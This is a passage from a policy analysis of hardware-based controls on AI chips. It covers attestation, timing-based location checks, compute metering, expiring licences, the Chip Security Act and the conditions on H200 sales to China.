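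| Limits on links | Chips cannot join into a large training cluster | Nvidia has sold chips with slower links; selective limits are only a design |
| Expiring licence | The chip stops unless a regulator renews its licence | Design |
| Flexible guarantee | The chip runs only jobs that satisfy a rule | Design |

### Proving a chip's identity

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and state with a unique secret key stored inside it. A matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. To test a chip, a checker sends it a new random number. The chip adds a description of the firmware it is running, signs both with the secret key and sends back the result. The number is different every time, so replaying an old answer does not work. Cloud companies already use attestation to check that nobody has interfered with the software on their servers, according to *The Chip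 Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by CAIS Action Fund, an American group that lobbies on AI safety.

Attestation would have made the alleged deception in the Super Micro case much harder, because a dummy server can carry a copied label but has no key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first screen chips by serial number, then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and checking its signature. But a chip produces the same valid signature in Shanghai as in Singapore, so checking its location requires another measurement.

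### Timing a reply

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply, the signal can have spent at most half that time travelling each way, so

distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × (reply time ÷ 2)

Suppose a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then no more than 200,000 × 0.0025 = 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

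Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables bend, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make a chip look further away than it is. A poor network can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot make a chip in China look as if it is in Singapore. Using servers in several cities narrows the location further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

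The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, while CAIS Action Fund estimates about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Either is usually accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

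IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared this method with satellite positioning and found it much less precise but harder to falsify. Engineers have since built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The highest annual estimate is less than the value of one shipment that Malaysian customs stopped in June 2026.

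Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed whether various ways of locating a chip were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods included timed replies, inventory software, and physical, mail-in and video inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to mail-in checks and rate random return requests as highly effective. The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Feldgoise would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results, and thinks nobody can know how many smugglers the extra trouble would deter.

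### What the timing cannot show

The check works only on a chip that is installed and connected to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Much smuggling happens earlier, while the chips are still in crates. Nvidia says it accounted for Megaspeed's missing chips by visiting more warehouses, and a chip in storage could not have answered a challenge. A broken chip cannot answer either, nor can one running in Shanghai on an isolated network. A missing reply therefore gives investigators a lead, but they still have to find out what happened to the chip.

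Dishonest owners might also falsify the delays. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) argued that attackers can only lengthen a delay, which would make a chip look suspiciously distant. Avellar and Grunewald think some attackers could also shorten it. A cautious checker can allow for this by assuming the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A 5-millisecond reply then places the chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore, still far from Hainan.

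This limit holds only if the reply came from the chip and the server timing it can be trusted. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and proposes identifying chips by their hardware fingerprints instead. Avellar and Grunewald nonetheless rate the timing method as highly effective, because a check can be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. They would keep a central register of where each chip should be and send inspectors when the timing looked wrong.

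A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The million or so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would all pass a location check. The check would help against smuggling, but the rented chips would need the customer checks that section 744.24 now encourages.

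### Nvidia's tool

In December 2025, Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, free and optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the aim as helping with "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Neoclouds will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

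According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, though some of those are not Nvidia's. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports only for its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the requirement will do little about the H100s that smugglers moved in 2024.

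Like BIS's rules on remote access, the requirement puts pressure on a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips but very little on a shell company that places a single order.

### Counting the work

An on-chip meter would count the operations a chip performs and report a signed total. A supplier could then limit how much computing a buyer does, even in the buyer's own building, where no cloud provider tracks usage.

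Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data passing over its links. But engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must resist cheating by its owner. A tamper-resistant meter still needs research and development, and no working prototype exists.

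A meter's count also doesn't show what the operations were for. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model with 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The run takes about 290 days, and each chip's meter records 10^22 operations. If the same chips answered users' questions at the same pace for the same time, their meters would record the same totals.

Ansari describes programs that use measurements such as power draw and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other computing, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. These results come from data centres whose operators were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the programs on operators who were.

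### Limiting the links

Training a model and answering questions with it differ more clearly in how much the chips communicate. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, so restricting the connections between chips would hinder it, but a few dozen chips could still answer a user's question.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 had a crude built-in limit, slower communication between chips, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s, so a modest reduction in that speed does not prevent training. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described a stricter design called a fixed set. Each chip would communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, identified by their cryptographic keys, and very slowly with everything else.

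The speed outside the group would have to be very low. The updates for a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them takes half a second at 400 gigabytes per second, the speed of the H800's links, and more than three minutes at one gigabyte per second. The slower speed would severely delay a developer who repeats the exchange many thousands of times, though training methods that exchange updates less often would recover some of the lost time.

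If the fixed group were one Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips, it could serve a large model to users but would need more than four years to do 10^25 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. Despite the limit, a developer could still generate practice answers on many racks at once. Nvidia would also have to build the restriction into the chip or its firmware securely enough that the owner could not remove it, and no one has shown a working version.

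### Licences that run out

An expiring licence would limit how long a chip keeps working after it leaves the supplier. The chip would contain an allowance of time or computation and stop when the allowance ran out, unless a regulator had approved more.

In 2024, James Petrie published a design called offline licensing, in which a chip needs a regulator's approval to keep running. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the regulator. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence containing that number, and the chip checks the signature before it continues. The number is different each time, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence. The chip needs no internet connection because the owner can carry the messages in and out. Petrie thought a firmware update might be enough to add offline licensing to chips with the right security features, apparently including the H100, though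 it would remain vulnerable to physical attack.

Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which builds the licence into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each check licences independently and control a part that the chip cannot work without. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but they would be spread across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them.

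Expiring licences would make chips more like the food that a blockaded country has to keep importing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 40,000 H100-equivalents a month into China in 2025. If each had arrived with a new 90-day licence that nobody could renew, China could have run at most about 120,000 of them at once, instead of a stock that grew to 660,000 by the end of the year.

Smuggling would also lose money, even if customs officers never intercepted a shipment. A chip that might otherwise run for five years would be worth perhaps a twentieth as much to a buyer who could use it for only three months. The smuggler would have to sell the chip for less than it cost, so the markup m in the break-even formula would be negative.

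These results depend on the regulator renewing licences only for the right owners. A front company in Malaysia could request renewals for chips it had already sent to China, so the regulator would need a location check as well. Whoever holds the signing key also has power over every chip that depends on it. If the regulator lost its key, made a mistake or stopped work during a government shutdown, honest owners' data centres could stop running.

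### Checking a rule before running a job

A meter or a licence applies one rule fixed in advance. In 2025, Petrie and three colleagues proposed a more general system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all the chip's instructions and data. Before the chip ran a job, the guarantee processor would check that the job satisfied the current rules, which the parties could update.

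Suppose a rule forbids training any model with more than 10^25 operations without approval. The guarantee processor would have to keep a signed running total with each model, so that moving a half-trained model to other chips did not reset the count. It could block the next batch of work once the total reached the limit. In principle, this would not require showing anyone the model or its data, because an inspector would need only the signed result.

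Ansari points out that although the guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, defeating it would defeat the whole system. Ansari also notes that it would handle everything entering and leaving the AI chip, and researchers have not worked out how much this would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the processor on open-source security designs, which outsiders could examine for flaws.

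Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into widespread use. If work started now, the controls would be in widespread use between 2032 and 2034. By then, if Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 came true, Huawei might be making more than ten million H100-equivalents a year without such controls. Ansari adds that these mechanisms need concentrated chip manufacturing, which may not last until they are ready.

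Ansari also thinks that tamper evidence is a better goal than tamper-proof chips when the opponent is a state. The seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment work this way, since nobody can break them without leaving a trace. This only helps if someone can inspect the equipment. A broken seal in a Malaysian data centre could lead to an investigation, but American inspectors cannot walk into a Chinese one.

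### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, originally wanted a law directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports. The bill kept only the tracking part of Foster's plan. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that it left performance throttling and other intrusive methods to a later study and excluded consumer hardware.

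CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause stating that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside an approved area. The group describes the clause as a ban, but the quoted words only prevent the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand kill switches. They would not prevent Nvidia from building one or Congress from requiring one in another law. The group also quoted a version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee later revised.

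The committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits, so the Act would not require timed replies. Rehman says the department would choose the method, whereas Dorsey says companies would. The quoted text makes the department responsible for imposing the requirement, but the department could presumably let companies choose how to meet it.

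Rehman, who admits having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise ones and that the deadlines are too long. The committee gave the department a year instead of the original bill's 180 days. It also allowed two years, up from one, for studying stronger mechanisms, and another two for requiring them. If the Act became law this month, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, and the department could decide not to require them at all.

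Under the committee's text, companies must notify the government if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. They would therefore have to report a chip that stopped replying, even without any sign of wrongdoing. The requirement is stricter than the Act's supporters usually suggest. CAIS Action Fund, for example, says that companies would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The stricter rule would create more work for honest companies, but it would also stop smugglers from avoiding reports by leaving chips disconnected.

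The Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, to which supporters also want to attach the MATCH Act. In July 2026 the Senate managers' package of amendments included both, along with a measure giving Congress more say over chip exports, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill that month over its cost and the Iran war. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and by October the two chambers were reconciling their versions.

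On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lawmakers on the committee want the bills included in the defence bill. As of 5 December the Chip Security Act had not become law, and Congress had not yet settled the defence bill's final text.

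### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's public position has been "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a way into a system that its owner doesn't know about or control. Nvidia argues that deliberately weakening a chip would give criminals and hostile governments something to exploit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations added that the requirements could make American companies less competitive, and that many data centres have no outside network connection through which a chip could reply.

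The objection that tracking may be infeasible is now the weakest of these. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the conversation. But Nvidia has since decided to require foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool, which is hard to reconcile with that objection. For data centres without a network connection, the Act allows on-site audits, or certification by an American company that controls the chips.

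Beijing has made the backdoor objection too. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chinese government had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because doubts about Nvidia help Huawei. But the Chip Security Act, then only a bill, had already given Beijing an argument against American chips that buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might also find persuasive.

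CAIS Action Fund replies that location software is not a backdoor, since it would be open about its purpose, use existing security channels and have no access to the owner's data. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages. Officials abandoned that chip after security experts objected that others might exploit the same weakness. The comparison is poor for location software, because a timed reply sends only a signature. It fits the guarantee processor better, because the processor would monitor everything the chip did, although its designers want outsiders to be able to inspect it and would keep the data private.

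The group also quotes Nvidia's own statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. This answers the security objection but raises an enforcement problem, because a smuggler can switch off anything the owner controls. Reporting requirements can still work, since exporters can be asked about chips that stop reporting. An expiring licence cannot leave the owner in control, because its purpose is to let someone else stop the chip.

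Nvidia's objection is therefore much stronger against licences than against location checks. A stolen signing key could let smugglers license their own chips, though it would not reveal anyone's data. An attacker who prevented renewals could shut down data centres worldwide. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the United States not to withhold renewals in an unrelated dispute. The debate may soon turn to these questions, since Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

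## Which safety conditions can be enforced through the supply of chips?

A regulator who could switch off a chip would still need to decide what its owner must do to keep it running, and be able to check whether the owner had done it. The table lists nine possible conditions, starting with those whose breach is easiest to detect. The first ones concern the chips and the people who hold them, and the last ones concern the models produced with them.

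| Condition | What someone must observe | Who can observe it | What can follow a breach | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chips for a named buyer | Who is buying, and who owns the buyer | The seller and BIS | Fine the seller, refuse the next order | The buyer sets up a new company |
| Cap on quantity | Total shipments | The seller, the foundry and BIS | Stop shipping | Smuggled chips and other products escape the count |
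| Chips stay at a declared site | Each chip's identity and location | Inspectors, or a server that times replies | Investigate, refuse more chips | Chips sit in storage, offline or where inspectors cannot go |
| Customers are screened | Who rents the chips | The cloud provider | Close the account | A front company rents them |
| Large training runs are reported or capped | Operations per customer | The cloud provider and its auditors | Close the account before the run ends | The customer splits the run or uses its own chips |
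| Some kinds of work are barred | The content of the job | The customer, or a provider that reads the job | Close the account, prosecute those who knew | Forbidden and permitted jobs look alike from outside |
| The data centre and model weights are secured | Locks, networks, staff and copies | The operator and visiting auditors | Withdraw approval for more chips | One stolen copy is enough |
| Models pass dangerous-capability tests before release | How the finished model performs | The developer and any testers it admits | Delay the release, if the law or the developer allows | The developer skips the tests, or the tests miss something |
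| The model itself behaves safely | What the model does in use | The developer and whoever runs the model | Retrain or withdraw it | Nobody can withdraw published weights |

The supplier has nearly the same penalties for every condition. It can refuse to sell more chips and, if it owns the data centre, cut the customer off. But the less directly a condition concerns the chips, the less the supplier can find out. Nvidia and TSMC know how many chips they have shipped. A cloud provider knows how much computing each customer has used, but usually nothing about its purpose. Until a finished model is public, only its developer and the people the developer gives access to know how it answers dangerous questions.

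Even the first condition depends on knowing who owns the buyer. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Entity List restrictions to businesses at least half owned by listed companies, so that a listed company could not simply buy through a subsidiary. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, unless it chose to prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). During the suspension, the law did not automatically bar a listed company's unlisted subsidiary, even if an exporter could easily trace the link.

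### How reliable the checks are

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated three of the six checks on chip location high: on-site inspections, random return requests and timed replies. They rated both checks on customers medium. Of the two checks on use, they gave a low rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing a cloud provider has supplied.

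Avellar and Grunewald rated the checks with three kinds of opponent in mind: a well-funded organisation linked to a state, a company that buys through shell companies, and a broker set up to resell chips to forbidden destinations. A high rating means that all three would find the check difficult to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and a low rating means that an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and that they did not test the checks. They weighed costs in the same informal way.

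Some of the ratings look generous. According to the Super Micro indictment, the defendants staged dummy servers for an on-site inspection, and Avellar and Grunewald list ways a capable opponent could falsify a timed reply. By their definitions, those weaknesses suggest a medium rating. The high rating for inspections makes more sense if inspectors check credentials and equipment as Avellar and Grunewald advise.

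The order of the ratings is easier to trust than their levels because it reflects the evidence each check uses. A location check examines a physical object, which can only be in one place. A customer check relies on company filings, and a check on declared use relies on what the customer chooses to say.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that imperfect checks become stronger in combination because each makes evasion more expensive. If three independent checks each caught half of all violations, only one violation in eight would get past all three. But checks on customers may not be independent, since a front company with a real office, a plausible business and clean filings could pass several of them. Adding a location check to a customer check helps more than adding a second customer check, because a smuggler has to defeat it by different means.

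### The conditions on H200 sales

The most detailed conditions now in force apply to sales inside China of chips such as the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and faster memory. Under BIS's rule of January 2026, a seller must make nine certifications to have its licence application reviewed case by case. Otherwise BIS presumes that it will refuse the application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check some of these conditions while the chips are still in the United States. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and they must already have been on sale to American customers when the rule came out. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample that it chooses from every shipment. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors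 Exported to China* (2026) describes this testing as verifying "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications such as speed, memory and the rate at which chips exchange data. The testing would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip than the licence allowed, but it can't show what the buyer does with the chip.

The rule also caps the computing power that China and Macau may receive from each chip model at half of what American customers have bought since that model went on sale. If American customers had bought two million H200s, Chinese buyers could have up to a million. Those chips would provide one and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate for all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The rule sets no ceiling on China's total compute, because the cap rises with American purchases and applies to each model separately.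 Chinese buyers could also buy AMD's comparable MI325X, for example, under its own cap.

Because the testing must take place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through American customs on their way to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a 25 per cent tariff applies to such chips when they enter the country for resale abroad, which in effect carries out President Trump's promise that a quarter of H200 sales revenue would go to the United States. The government therefore collects its share at the same border where it can check the chips, and it gains financially from each sale it approves.

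The other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The chips must not be used for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The buyer must screen its customers to keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely. The seller must give BIS the buyer's screening procedures, a description of its physical security, and a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out computing must also promise not to pass on weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

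These terms cover prohibited work and even model security, but nearly all the evidence of whether buyers comply is in China. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by any method it considers appropriate, but it cannot enter a Chinese data centre without permission. Although it can punish a seller in the United States for a false certification, the seller relies largely on what the buyer tells it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a customer's signed assurance will not protect an exporter if other facts suggest it is false.

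The condition on weights is especially hard to enforce. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because publication gives the weights to everyone. Chinese companies publish many of their best models. But a company that also owns Ascend processors or older Nvidia chips could say it used those instead, and outsiders cannot reliably tell from the weights which chips trained the model.

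BIS has also relaxed its policy where it is least able to check how chips are used. It may approve H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in Hangzhou, but its default is still to refuse them for the same company's data centre in Singapore. Morgan Lewis interprets this as a way to stop Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries, which makes sense if the aim is to deny them chips. If the aim were to govern use, Singapore would be the better destination, because American inspectors could visit with the local government's consent.

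### Who received the licences

Public information about compliance is mostly about who received licences, because few of the chips have been put to use in China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was the main obstacle. In January, Mayer Brown had noted reports that Chinese customs were holding up the chips and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

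The first H200 deliveries to China came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but American export law counts it as part of China. By early November about 600,000 H200s were being held there, according to a Reuters report cited in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

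That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the third quarter were $2.4 billion, for the generation of chips that includes the H200. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 chips. The rest may have been stock that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, or the Reuters figure may be too high. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. So far, China's import limits have restricted the number of chips more than the American cap has.

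The checks on buyers look weak. In *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (2026), Swanson, Huang and Bradsher of the New York Times investigated companies that BIS had cleared to handle the chips. One was New Matrix, a 17-month-old firm permitted to assemble H200s into servers. According to Times of AI, they found that its registered address in Beijing was an empty office, and that two of its main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. The company did not respond to the newspaper, and these findings are not an official determination. The reporters had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved firm, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

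A front company is a particular problem when it assembles servers, because an assembler stands between Nvidia and the eventual user. BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and Nvidia said it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. Neither statement explains the empty offices. The reporters relied on corporate records and a visit to the address, so BIS could presumably have discovered the same things before approving the licence. Or it may have known about the ownership links and approved the company anyway.

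*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that supports the second possibility in general, though not for New Matrix. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, and two of them said that he had sometimes overridden objections from other departments. Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts because the sources are anonymous and licence applications are confidential. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would require BIS to notify Congress 30 days before issuing such a licence.

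BIS has more money and people for enforcement than before. It says it hired more than 90 enforcement officers this year and imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025. Mayer Brown reported that BIS's 2026 budget set aside at least $10 million for enforcing restrictions on the users and uses of AI chips. That $10 million is less than half a per cent of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter.

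None of this reporting shows whether anyone has used a licensed H200 for military work. The evidence so far is about the first condition on the ladder. BIS appears to have approved companies whose ownership and premises deserved closer scrutiny.

### Approved data centres

BIS can vet data centre operators outside China in advance and make them validated end users, so that exporters can supply them without applying for a licence each time. The operators must keep an inventory of their chips, report to BIS twice a year and agree to visits from American officials.

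A status that exempts an operator from individual licensing makes conditions easier to enforce in two ways. Inspectors can compare the chips in the building with a list of what should be there, and they usually have no such list for ordinary buyers. BIS can also withdraw the status, which would leave the operator waiting for individual licences while its competitors expanded.

The Biden administration tried to add security to these conditions. Its Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave validated end users baseline security duties, some of which were due to begin on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) quotes BIS's aim of having companies store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad "only under stringent security conditions". But BIS declined to enforce the rule and later repealed most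 of it, so validated end users probably never had to meet the extra duties.

Security is one of the more practical conditions for a chip supplier to impose, because an auditor can inspect a building's defences before anything goes wrong. For example, a supplier could require a site to limit its outgoing network traffic. Copying a model with a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The slower connection could still carry around 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, which is enough to serve many users. An auditor could test the limit without seeing the model. The limit would not stop an employee from taking a disk out of the building, or recover weights that someone had already copied.

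### What a workload looks like from outside

To limit large training runs or bar some kinds of work, a supplier needs evidence of what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that a cloud provider already records the chips and hours it bills for, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network traffic they use. These records do not cover companies that use their own chips.

The programs mentioned earlier, which try to tell AI training from other computing, use such measurements, along with how heavily each machine uses its processors and memory. Researchers trained some of these programs on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a university computing cluster. Analysts at RAND suggested also measuring the proportion of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, because neural network computation consists mostly of that operation.

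A classifier with the reported accuracy of 95 per cent could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are training runs that it should report. If the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, it will flag 95 of those runs and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. The provider could reduce false alarms by examining only jobs that use thousands of chips, which it can identify from its billing records. That helps with the largest runs, but those are also the easiest to find without a classifier.

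Large training runs are also easier to detect than small ones from electricity use. BLOOM, a language model that an international research group trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. In a data centre drawing 10 megawatts, that is 1.5 per cent of the load and would be hard to notice on the building's meter. A run that occupied 10,000 H100s for most of a year would be nearly the whole load. Even then, the meter reading would not show whether the chips were training a model or running a climate simulation of the same size. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

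A developer could disguise a training run by pausing it at intervals, adding meaningless calculations, or mixing it with ordinary customer traffic. Each method wastes some computing power, and nobody has systematically measured how much waste it would take to fool the detection programs. The programs are also less accurate when a customer spreads the training across several providers.

Even a better classifier would not reliably show whether a training run is for barred work. When a model trains on text, the processor's operations depend mainly on the model's size and design and on how much text it processes at a time, and hardly at all on the subject of the text. Training on papers about antibiotics could produce the same power use, memory traffic and operation count as training on papers about toxins. Outside measurements can suggest that a large training run is under way, but finding out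 its purpose requires examining the data, the people involved or the finished model.

### Work that needs little computing

BIS already restricts some AI training according to its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald describe a policy under which American people and companies may need a licence to help train a model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy covers work for organisations headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Because it covers services as well as goods, it can apply to an American engineer or cloud company even when no chip is transferred.

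A condition on how chips are used can be enforced only if someone knows the customer's purpose. A customer designing a weapon will not disclose it, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy may see nothing suspicious. Comparing the order with the customer's line of business might raise questions about a biology laboratory with unusually heavy use, but not about a front company whose business fits the order. An insider may be a better source of information, as in the Toshiba case.

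Avellar and Grunewald also warn, in a footnote, that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional computing power, so a determined organisation could run them on domestic or smuggled chips. They regard checks on use as one layer of enforcement, not the main protection against such an opponent.

ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024 for scientific research, took about 10^24 operations to train. A cluster just below BIS's remote-access threshold could do that in under six weeks. Adapting an existing model takes far less computation. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of specialised text would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, by the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one H100 could do that in roughly four hours, and several servers with eight chips each could do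 it in a few minutes.

A cap on large training runs targets developers of the most capable general models. It gives little protection against a group that downloads such a model and trains it for a narrow and dangerous purpose, even if every provider counts its customers' computing operations perfectly.

### Where control of the chips stops helping

Owners, locations, customer accounts and running jobs are all tied to particular chips. A model is tied to particular chips only during training, so a supplier that later shut down every chip used to train it would not remove the model.

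American law has also tried to control the export of models themselves. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it. BIS also extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to weights, so that a model trained in another country on chips made with American technology could fall under American export law, as the chips did.

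Officials could therefore write a rule that covered models as well as chips, but enforcing it would have been much harder. Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers, but model weights can leave a country over an ordinary internet connection. The companies most likely to obey were established American developers, which already had commercial reasons to keep their private weights secure. BIS abandoned the rule before it was clear whether it would affect other companies.

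Control over chips could still give a government leverage over models if someone else supplied evidence about those models. BIS might, for example, allow a developer to buy chips on condition that independent testers examine each new model before release. If the testers found a breach, BIS would refuse the developer more chips. The condition would have to cover all the developer's models, because otherwise the developer could claim to have trained an untested one on different hardware. Like the penalty in the remote-access rule, the threat of refusal would work best on a company that keeps needing new chips.

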